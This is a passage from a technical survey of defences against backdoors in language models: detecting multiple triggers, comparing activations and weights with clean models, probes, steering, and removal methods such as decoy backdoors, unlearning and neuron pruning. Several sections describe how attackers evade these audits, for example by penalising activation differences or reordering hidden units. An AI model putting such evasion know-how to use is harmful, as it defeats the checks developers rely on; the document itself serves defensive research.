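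More triggers could cause the scanner's grouping step to miss some or all of them. If the leaked examples for each trigger form their own group, keeping only the largest group discards the other triggers. If the triggers have the same fixed output, their examples may end up in one group, but each trigger then appears in only some of them. With $m$ equally common triggers, each one appears in at most $1/m$ of the outputs. This maximum is right at the 33% threshold for three triggers and below it for four. The scanner might then keep only the shared output and miss every trigger. Scoring fragments from all the groups, with a lower threshold, should reduce both problems but would produce more candidates to check.

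If a method finds each of $m$ triggers independently with probability $p$, then

$$
P(\text{at least one}) = 1-(1-p)^m, \qquad P(\text{all}) = p^m .
$$

If a defender has an independent probability $p = 0.3$ of finding each of three triggers, the chance of finding at least one is 66% and the chance of finding all three is 2.7%. Finding one is enough to reject the model, but a repair has to disable all three.

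The detections are probably not independent, however, because some models are harder to scan than others. Suppose $p$ is 0.9 for half of all models and 0.1 for the rest. The average is 0.5, so the formula gives an 87.5% chance of finding at least one of three triggers. The actual chance is 99.9% for the first half and 27.1% for the second, for an average of 63.5%. The grouping step could also lower $p$ as an attacker adds triggers.

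### Training a clean model to match the suspect

A defender who has a clean model of a similar kind can compare the two. Haselhorst and colleagues train the clean model to reproduce the suspect's internal activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Hardly any of these will contain the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's ordinary computation but not its backdoor. They then score a new prompt $x$ by the difference that remains, summed over the layers $\ell$:

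$$
s(x) = \sum_{\ell} \Big[ 1 - \cos\big(h_\ell^{\text{clean}}(x),\, h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big) \Big].
$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activation at the last token of the prompt. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts, with each group covering one topic or kind of request.

One suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that were about Harry Potter but did not express an obsession scored about six standard deviations above ordinary ones. Prompts about an obsession with another fictional world also stood out, with reported scores between 2.7 and 5.0 in different parts of the paper. A defender can therefore learn about a trigger from prompts that resemble it.

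The method also detected each part of a two-part trigger. A model argued for redistribution only when the user both claimed a federal position and asked for a view on policy. Questions about education policy scored 3.1 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and claims to be a civil rights lawyer scored 3.0. A defender would still have to recognise that the two belong together. The top ten groups for this backdoor scored 0.32 on a measure where a perfect ranking scores 1.

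The method is not limited to one trigger. Each of several alternative triggers should raise the scores of similar prompts, though Haselhorst and colleagues did not test this. With more triggers, one is more likely to occur in the ordinary prompts. The clean model could then learn that part of the backdoor too, which would shrink the difference.

When the trigger is an arbitrary string, there are no similar prompts that could reveal it. For two models that give harmful answers when a meaningless suffix is added to the prompt, the highest-scoring groups were requests for help with crimes such as bombings and cyberattacks. This suggests that someone tampered with the models' refusals, but it does not reveal the suffix. Some of the difference may also be unrelated to tampering, because the clean model was not an ancestor of the suspect models and had its own refusal training. The researchers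 had also included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers in their collection, so a general collection might reveal less.

They conclude that an attacker can't suppress the signal without sacrificing the backdoor, but their figures are less reassuring. When they trained the Harry Potter backdoor with a penalty for differing from the clean model, one version still worked 48% of the time, while the Harry Potter group fell from 1st to 31st place out of 518, just outside the top 5%. An attacker might well accept that trade. Hughes and colleagues used a similar penalty and found that its effect on the backdoor depends on the target behaviour. Backdoors for negative sentiment still worked 68% of the time on average, excluding an 8-billion-parameter model that the penalty ruined. Backdoors for harmful compliance worked only about 9% of the time, compared with 39% without the penalty.

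### Comparing weights with the base model

If the exact base model is public, a defender can subtract its weights from the suspect model's. Petrowitsch and colleagues did this for backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. Their best method takes the main directions of the weight change in each layer and translates them into vocabulary tokens, using an estimate of how the later layers would transform each direction. In 11 of 12 settings, a word naming the backdoor's behaviour was among the first ten tokens. However, the researchers knew which word to look for, while an auditor would have to notice it among unrelated ones.

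Training the backdoored model not to make the target words more likely on clean inputs hid the backdoor from comparisons of outputs and activations, but not from comparisons of weights. Reordering the network's hidden units, or training only the layers that read from the residual stream, hid it only from comparisons of weights. No single method withstood both kinds of evasion, so it is sensible to run both kinds of comparison, although an attacker might combine the evasions too.

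Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained harmless control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. A method that looks for the trigger in the weights ranked it as highly in a control as in the backdoored model. The method had found a phrase that the model learned to recognise, so the defender still has to test whether the phrase changes the model's behaviour. When the target behaviour dominated the training data, the method listed words from that behaviour first instead of the trigger. A strong backdoor might hide a weaker one in the same way.

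In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that comparing each neuron of a fine-tuned model with its counterpart in the base model helps an auditor discover hidden behaviours.

### Probes and steering

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, built probes for backdoored models from the *Sleeper Agents* work. They compared the activations for opposite answers to general questions, such as whether the model is doing something dangerous, and took the difference:

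$$
v = \overline{h}_{\text{yes}} - \overline{h}_{\text{no}} .
$$

The projection $v \cdot h(x)$ then accurately predicted whether the model was about to misbehave on prompt $x$. Building the probe requires no triggered prompts, but it requires an idea of what the misbehaviour might be. The probe can detect a backdoor only when a prompt triggers it, so it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to showing beforehand that the model has no backdoor. One probe could cover several triggers if they all put the model in a similar state, but triggers with different targets may need separate probes.

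*Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether such a direction can switch a backdoor off. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs, so $h$ becomes $h + \alpha v$. In 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters, a direction built from six of the earlier probe questions worked no better than random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't know the trigger. No single adjustment disabled the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the model, and multiple-choice tests could miss the damage to written answers.

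This result does not count against probes as detectors, because a direction can indicate a behaviour without causing it, as some of the trigger features in Gaperon did.

Qin, Hua and colleagues used steering to search for a backdoor's trigger. They learned steering vectors that produce a known target behaviour without the trigger, then interpreted the vectors for clues to the trigger. They looked only for triggers with a meaning, such as a particular year. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. If several triggers lead to the same behaviour, one steering vector may be enough to produce it, and interpreting that vector may reveal only one of the triggers or a mixture of them.

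## Defences for several unknown triggers

A search that finds one trigger can leave others working, and ordinary safety training left the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* largely intact. Some defences therefore try to disable backdoors without finding the triggers. A developer can apply these defences while training a model or after receiving one that someone else trained. Most assume something about the form of the triggers or the attacker's aim.

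### Small models that absorb the triggers

In the linear classifier described earlier, the large error on a mislabelled review causes a large change in the trigger's weight. If a second model already predicts the wrong label, the combined error is small, and training barely changes the first model.

Graf, Liu and Chen (2024), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, used this principle in a defence for text classifiers, called Nested Product of Experts. They trained the main model together with several small models that pick up simple shortcuts, such as a rare word that always comes with one label. Let $r(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the main model gives to label $y$, and $b_j(y \mid x)$ the probability from small model $j$. A gate gives each small model a weight $g_j$ for each input, and the weights add up to 1. The combined prediction is

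$$
p = \operatorname{softmax}\big(\log r + \beta q\big), \qquad q(y) = \sum_j g_j \log b_j(y \mid x),
$$

where $\beta$ sets the influence of the small models. This amounts to multiplying the main model's probabilities by those of the small models and rescaling the result to add up to 1. Training reduces the error of $p$, but the developer later uses only the main model.

Suppose there are two labels, $\beta = 1$, and the main model gives the attacker's label a probability of 50% on a poisoned review. Trained alone, the main model would have an error of 0.5. If the small models together give that label 95%, the combined prediction is also 95%, so the error is 0.05 and the training signal towards the trigger is a tenth as strong. On a clean review, the small models should be less certain, so the main model learns nearly as usual.

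A single small model may learn a rare-word trigger but miss one based on writing style. Graf and colleagues therefore pretrained each small model to recognise one type of trigger: rare tokens, an inserted sentence, an unusual sentence structure or a style. The defender invents the triggers used in this pretraining, so they don't need to know the attacker's exact triggers, but they do have to guess which types the attacker might use.

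One test used film reviews poisoned with three types of trigger at once (rare tokens and a fixed sentence at 5% each, and a sentence structure at 10%). The attack success rate (ASR) was 94.8% without a defence, 34.6% with one small model and 26.0% with several. An unpoisoned model scored 17.5%, so with several small models the triggers still flipped about 10% of the inputs that would otherwise have been classified correctly, compared with 94% without a defence. Skipping the pretraining lowered the ASR further, to 19.7%, so the guess about trigger types did not help here.

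Tuning the defence is harder with several triggers. The developer has no list of poisoned examples, so Graf and colleagues build a substitute test set from examples on which the small models are confident and the main model is not. If the small models have detected only one type of trigger, the test set contains only that type and the defence appears perfect. The researchers therefore also compare the share of training data that each setting flags, since an unusually low share suggests that some triggers were missed.

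In this method's threat model, all the triggers push towards one label, as the three names used by Sivapiromrat and colleagues do. A small model should learn such names easily. But the tests covered only classification, and a model that writes free text can have target behaviours that are much harder for a small model to predict.

### A training prompt that describes the backdoor

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes a simpler measure for fine-tuning. The developer adds a system prompt to the training data saying that the assistant is malicious only when the user's message contains "an unusual token", then removes the prompt after training. In the paper's tests, the trigger then largely failed to produce misaligned answers under neutral system prompts, although the researchers had not told the model what the trigger was or which examples contained it.

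The regression model of Clarke and colleagues suggests why this could work. If a prompt already accounts for the bad behaviour, training may link that behaviour less strongly to the trigger alone. Prompts that called the assistant malicious without mentioning a trigger were much less effective, but prompts that mentioned a trigger and described the behaviour only as "an unusual behaviour" still worked.

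One such prompt could in principle cover several triggers, because it doesn't name any of them. However, "James Bond" is not an unusual token, so the wording might not fit the names that Sivapiromrat and colleagues used. The measure also leaves the behaviour in the model, and a prompt like the one used in training could bring it out again.

### Planting known backdoors to overwrite an unknown one

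A developer who receives a finished model can't control how the model learned its backdoors. Locphylax, a defence by Lin and colleagues, plants two more backdoors in it. These can overwrite the output of an old backdoor, so that the attacker's trigger produces the defender's sentence instead. The defender can then train the model to stop producing that sentence.

The first stage adds up the prediction errors on clean examples, on examples with the first planted trigger and on examples with the second. It also adds a clustering loss, which is small when every triggered example lies close to the averages for both triggers in the model's last layer. The second stage trains on clean examples and on triggered examples with their correct answers.

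Lin and colleagues tested Locphylax against triggers consisting of a word, a phrase or a long passage. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) in percent, averaged over the three kinds of trigger.

| Defence | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.60 | 94.98 | 99.33 |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 41.47 | 90.29 | 89.58 |
| Distillation from a cleaned copy | 60.06 | 55.33 | 89.33 |
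| PDB (plants one defensive backdoor) | 39.87 | 18.13 | 39.00 |
| Fine-mixing | 18.73 | 27.49 | 9.42 |
| Locphylax | 5.88 | 2.92 | 4.42 |

Locphylax has the lowest average on every model, but other defences matched or beat it in some tests. Fine-mixing, which blends in the original model's weights, did better on Mistral with the long trigger (4.20% against 7.80%). PDB did better on Llama with the single word (6.39% against 7.50%). On Qwen with the single word, Fine-mixing and Locphylax tied at 8.25%. The paper claims improvements of 28.1% to 69.3% over existing methods, but Locphylax's average lead over Fine-mixing in these tests is only about 14 percentage points. Unlike Fine-mixing, though, Locphylax does not need the original weights.

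Measurements inside Qwen support the idea of overwriting. Before the defender planted any backdoors, the attention heads that mattered most to the attacker's backdoor were in layer 18. Afterwards they were in layer 4, as they were for the planted backdoors, and disabling one of these layer 4 heads cut the attacker's ASR by about 94%. The attacker's trigger apparently now worked through the same pathway as the planted backdoors.

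The attacks in the main tests were easy to overwrite, since the target behaviour was only to begin an answer with "Aha". When Lin and colleagues used a sentence structure as the trigger for harmful answers, Llama still gave harmful answers 23.07% of the time after the Locphylax defence. In another test, where the backdoored model first refused and then complied, Locphylax cut the attack success rate to zero on both models, but with only 26 test samples the true rate could still be as high as 11%.

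Lin and colleagues tested Locphylax only on models with a single attacker trigger, so their results don't show that it removes several unknown triggers. Several triggers with the same target might share enough of the network for the defender's planted backdoors to overwrite them all. Triggers with different targets would each have to start producing the defender's sentence, and they found that overwriting was incomplete even for one trigger until they added the clustering loss.

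### A decoy with the attacker's aim

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, gave the planted backdoor the same aim as the attacker's. In their main experiments, that aim was to make the model comply with harmful requests. They first measured how a trigger $t$ changes the activations in layer $\ell$, averaged over prompts:

$$
\Delta_\ell(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[h_\ell(x_i \text{ with } t) - h_\ell(x_i)\big].
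$$

In the middle and later layers, the activation changes caused by two triggers of the same type, such as two inserted strings, had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0. For some triggers of different types, such as a string and a writing style, the similarity was 0.6 to 0.8. This suggests a shared mechanism for switching from refusal to compliance. However, Iwahana and colleagues acknowledge that the activations could be similar just because both triggers lead to similar answers.

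To plant the decoy, the defender fine-tunes the model on 200 harmful requests that contain a known trigger and receive harmful answers. The training data also includes harmful requests that lack the trigger and receive refusals, so that the model doesn't become harmful in general. The defender then trains the model on 200 requests that contain the known trigger and receive refusals. The defender can also plant the decoy while the model is first learning from suspicious data, by mixing the decoy examples into the training set.

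Iwahana and colleagues report that the method substantially reduced the unknown trigger's ASR in Llama, Mistral and Qwen models and remained effective when one model had several unknown backdoors. This is more direct evidence about triggers from several attackers than the Locphylax tests provide. But the defender must know the attacker's aim, and defending against an attacker with three aims might require three decoys.

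The extra training on refusals may explain some of the effect. In a neuron-pruning study by Li and colleagues, safety fine-tuning alone reduced the ASR of similar backdoors to 1–3% in one Gemma and two Qwen models, but left it above 50% in two Llama models. A fair comparison would train a backdoored model on the same number of refusals without planting a decoy.

### Unlearning one backdoor and losing others

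Bouger and colleagues had a similar idea after finding that, in their models with eight backdoors, unlearning one trigger sometimes disabled others. To explain which other triggers stop working, they compare the changes each round of unlearning makes inside the model.

For every attention head and MLP layer $\ell$, they compare the output before and after unlearning backdoor $i$, on prompts containing the trigger of backdoor $b$. Let $\bar d_i^{(\ell)}$ be the average cosine distance between the two outputs. They compute the same quantity, $\bar d_b^{(\ell)}$, for the model in which they unlearned $b$ directly. The activation-shift distance adds up the differences:

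$$
\text{distance}(i,b) = \sum_{\ell} \left| \bar d_i^{(\ell)} - \bar d_b^{(\ell)} \right|.
$$

The distance is small when unlearning $i$ changes each part of the model about as much as unlearning $b$ would. It compares only the size of the changes, so it can be small even when two rounds of unlearning change the same head in different directions.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the French backdoor kept working through the early steps of unlearning another backdoor. Its attack success rate (ASR) then fell sharply once the distance dropped below a threshold. Unlearning the German or lower-case backdoor reached that threshold, but unlearning a fixed-sentence backdoor did not. Most of the effects held in both directions, for example between the language-switching and case-changing backdoors.

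The rank correlation between the distance and the remaining ASR was 0.875 to 0.945 in two Llama and two Qwen models, 0.721 in Gaperon-8B and 0.695 in Gaperon-1B. The paper presents the Llama and Qwen figures as averages over backdoors, but its detailed results show that three of the four are correlations over all backdoors pooled. Averaging the correlations for each backdoor gives 0.66 for Llama-3.2-1B and 0.73 for Qwen3-1.7B, partly because neither model had learned the lower-case backdoor well. Using Euclidean instead of cosine distance also lowers the correlation for Qwen3-8B from 0.904 to 0.725.

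A defender can't compute this distance for an unknown trigger, since the calculation needs prompts with that trigger and a model that has already unlearned it. The distance helps explain the transfer, but a defender can't use it to confirm that a suspect model is clean.

The fixed-sentence backdoors resisted the unlearning of other kinds of backdoor, and in Llama-3.1-8B their distance never came close to the point where they would have failed. But unlearning a fixed-sentence backdoor weakened some of the other kinds. This could be because fixed-sentence backdoors use a broader set of components. Removing one would then disturb components that other backdoors need, while removing another kind would leave enough components intact for the fixed-sentence backdoors to work.

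Lin and colleagues did remove a backdoor with a fixed output, which made the model begin its response with "Aha". They first planted new backdoors that overwrote it, whereas Bouger and colleagues went straight to unlearning. Overwriting may therefore be necessary to remove backdoors with fixed outputs, but the two studies used different models, triggers and training data.

Bouger and colleagues propose planting controlled backdoors and later removing them, much as Iwahana and colleagues do. Their experiment on Gaperon-8B comes closest to testing this. Unlearning the lower-case backdoor, which they had added, weakened the two language-switching backdoors from pretraining, so the effect can occur even when backdoors enter the model at different stages.

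The main limitation is still that each trigger consisted of three uncommon words, except in one test that used an owl emoji. Using "James Bond" or an unusual sentence structure as the trigger would be a harder test of transfer.

### Why separate triggers can disappear together

Separate detectors that act through shared components, as suggested earlier, would let triggers coexist and still disappear together. A simple model, which is not taken from these papers, shows how. Let the detectors for triggers A and B have strengths $a_A$ and $a_B$, and let the shared component have strength $g$. The scores for the two backdoors are

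$$
s_A = a_A\,g, \qquad s_B = a_B\,g.
$$

Trigger A doesn't activate B's detector, so the backdoors look independent in a test of attack success. Suppose all three strengths are 2 and a backdoor works when its score exceeds 2.5. Both scores start at 4. Training the model to ignore A lowers $a_A$ and $g$ at the same rate, because they contribute equally to $s_A$. When both reach 1, $s_A$ is 1 and $s_B$ is 2, so neither backdoor works, although B's detector hasn't changed.

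This would also explain the sharp drop that Bouger and colleagues observed, because B keeps working until $g$ falls below 1.25. A backdoor that acts through a different component would survive, as the fixed sentences did. If this is right, triggers with the same target may well be removable together, even if their words have nothing in common. An experiment could check this by unlearning one of the three names that Sivapiromrat and colleagues used and testing the other two.

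Shared components can hinder a defender if the model also needs them for ordinary tasks. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* argues that backdoors planted during pretraining may run through the model's normal machinery, so a defence that looks for unusual activations could miss them. Lin and colleagues found that triggered inputs lay outside the normal cluster in the last layer, but they tested backdoors planted by fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or direct editing, not during pretraining. Bouger and colleagues found almost no loss of general ability from unlearning, but their three benchmarks are in English and would not show whether unlearning a French trigger had damaged the model's French.

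*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) reports a less hopeful result for image classifiers. The researchers searched backdoored models for substitute triggers, then fine-tuned them on correctly labelled images containing those substitutes. On CIFAR-10, the ASR stayed above 95% for three of the four attacks. The researchers conclude that the backdoor occupies a broad region, so suppressing one trigger leaves others available. But the fine-tuning failed to suppress even the substitutes it targeted, so the experiment is a weak test of whether successful unlearning spreads to other triggers.

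### When unlearning redirects the trigger

Unlearning can also appear to work while the trigger still distorts the model's answers. One common method, gradient ascent, increases the error on poisoned examples so that the model stops giving the attacker's label. In *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026) describe how this can cause trigger shifting, in which the trigger pushes the model towards a different label instead. They credit Zhao and colleagues with identifying the effect earlier in 2026.

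The cause is visible in the gradient. Let $z_k$ be the model's score for label $k$, $p_k$ the resulting probability, and $y^*$ the attacker's label. The gradient of the error is

$$
\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{y^*}} = p_{y^*} - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k \quad \text{for } k \neq y^*.
$$

Gradient ascent lowers the score of the attacker's label and raises the score of each other label in proportion to its current probability. The most probable of these other labels therefore gains most, whether or not it is correct.

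With two labels, gradient ascent can reverse a trigger's effect instead of removing it. Suppose "James Bond" made a model call positive reviews negative. After gradient ascent, the name may make it call negative reviews positive. The usual attack success rate (ASR) test inserts the name only into positive reviews and counts the wrong answers, so the defence would appear completely successful. Chapagain and colleagues instead insert the trigger into every test example and compare the model's accuracy with that of a model trained only on clean data.

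Their own method trains the model to give the same answer with and without the trigger. For a clean example $x$ and a copy $x^t$ with the trigger inserted, it minimises

$$
\begin{aligned}
L ={}& \text{CE}\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda_1\Big[\text{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x^t)\big) + \text{KL}\big(f(x^t)\,\|\,f(x)\big)\Big] \\
&+ \lambda_2\Big[1 - \cos\big(h(x), h(x^t)\big)\Big] + \lambda_3\lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert^2 .
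\end{aligned}
$$

The first term is the ordinary classification error. The second measures the difference between the two sets of predicted probabilities, and the third compares the model's internal representations. The last keeps the weights $\theta$ close to their starting values $\theta_0$. The objective does not favour any other label merely because the attacker's label becomes less probable.

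The researchers tested five models on three text-classification datasets with three attacks, for a total of 45 settings. In 30 of them, the method came closer to the clean model's accuracy on triggered inputs than the best competing method did. In one Llama 2 test with a syntactic trigger, a competing method reduced the attack success rate (how often inputs flipped to the attacker's label) to 5.96%, while the new method left it at 19.96%. The competing method therefore looks better on attack success alone, even though its accuracy on triggered inputs was 12.10 points away from the clean model's and the new method's was only 0.36 points away.

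The competing methods had fewer flips to the attacker's label in 28 of the 45 settings. Some of the remaining flips are probably ordinary errors. On hate-speech data, for example, a BERT model still flipped 47.55% of inputs with a syntactic trigger, but its accuracy was within 0.12 points of the clean model's.

This method needs an estimate of the trigger, which Chapagain and colleagues obtain by clustering the training data to find suspicious examples and looking for words or structures those examples share. The objective allows the defender to sample from several triggers, but only those the clustering finds. The researchers did not measure the clustering's accuracy separately. Their warning about evaluation applies to any defence against several triggers, which should have to restore the correct answers as well as stop the attacker's.

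### Damping the neurons behind a backdoor

Li and colleagues, whose tests of trigger fragments appear earlier, published a neuron-pruning defence in July 2026. The defence first searches for a short string that makes the model respond to harmful requests the way it responds to ordinary ones. The strings it finds look like gibberish and have little in common with the attacker's triggers, but they work about as often.

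The defence then compares each MLP neuron's average activation with and without the strings it found. It selects neurons whose activation rises well above normal or changes sign by a large amount, and multiplies their weights by a small factor. This changes about 0.1% of the neurons and involves no retraining.

Across five models and four attacks, the average attack success rate (ASR) of the attacker's original triggers fell from 65.18% to 2.52%, while the models kept about 97% of their performance on ordinary tasks. The ASR stayed higher for Llama-2-7B, at 10.45%, and for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, where it fell from 56.53% to 7.33%. On Qwen2.5-7B, safety fine-tuning left a slightly lower average ASR for the original triggers than pruning did (1.22% against 1.46%).

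The researchers thus used strings unrelated to the attacker's trigger to find neurons that the trigger depended on. This is consistent with a shared component, but that component may not be part of the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues found that gradient searches produce general jailbreaks, and the neurons may just help any such string overcome refusals. Running the same search on a clean model would help distinguish these explanations.

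If the neurons contribute to harmful compliance in general, damping them could disable several triggers meant to produce it. Li and colleagues planted one attack at a time and did not test this. The search also depends on harmful requests, so it offers no obvious way to find a backdoor that mislabels film reviews. The researchers accepted a string only if it reached 90% of the original trigger's ASR, which a real defender would not know.

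### What each defence requires

All of these defences require control over training or access to the model's weights, so a customer who can only send prompts to a hosted model can't use them. The table lists the main requirements, with the amounts the researchers used.

| Defence | Access and prior knowledge | Data | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested Product of Experts | Control of training; likely trigger types if pretraining the small models | Full training set and a small clean set | Several small models trained beside the main one |
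| Inoculation prompting | Control of fine-tuning; a rough description of the trigger | No extra examples | Almost none |
| Locphylax | Weights | Clean subset of the training data | Two rounds of fine-tuning |
| Decoy backdoor | Weights; the attacker's aim | 200 examples to plant it, 200 to remove it, and further refusals | Two rounds of fine-tuning a small add-on |
| Unlearning one backdoor | Weights; one known or planted trigger | About 84 million tokens of web text, 1% of samples with the trigger | 20 training steps, plus 50 to plant backdoors |
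| Contrastive unlearning | Weights; poisoned examples or an estimated trigger | Clean labelled examples | Clustering and ten passes of fine-tuning |
| Neuron pruning | Weights; the attacker's aim | 50 harmful and 100 ordinary prompts | A string search, without retraining |

These requirements are modest compared with those of selective retraining, which needed the original weights and a poison-free training set. The unlearning experiment used the most text, and planting its backdoors took about 210 million more tokens. Further training of this kind can also lower a model's general performance. Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 74.7% to 70.0% while Bouger and colleagues planted the backdoors, and unlearning then changed it by at most half a point. They attribute the fall to the additional web text, not to the backdoors.

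A developer also needs to check whether the defence worked. The researchers knew the attacker's triggers and could test them afterwards, but a developer can test only the planted ones. If a planted trigger fails, the training worked on that trigger, but this is little evidence that it removed the others. A better check would be to plant a second group of backdoors with different trigger forms and targets, leave them out of the removal data, and measure how many survive. If the fixed-sentence triggers in that group still work, an attacker's fixed-sentence trigger may well work too.
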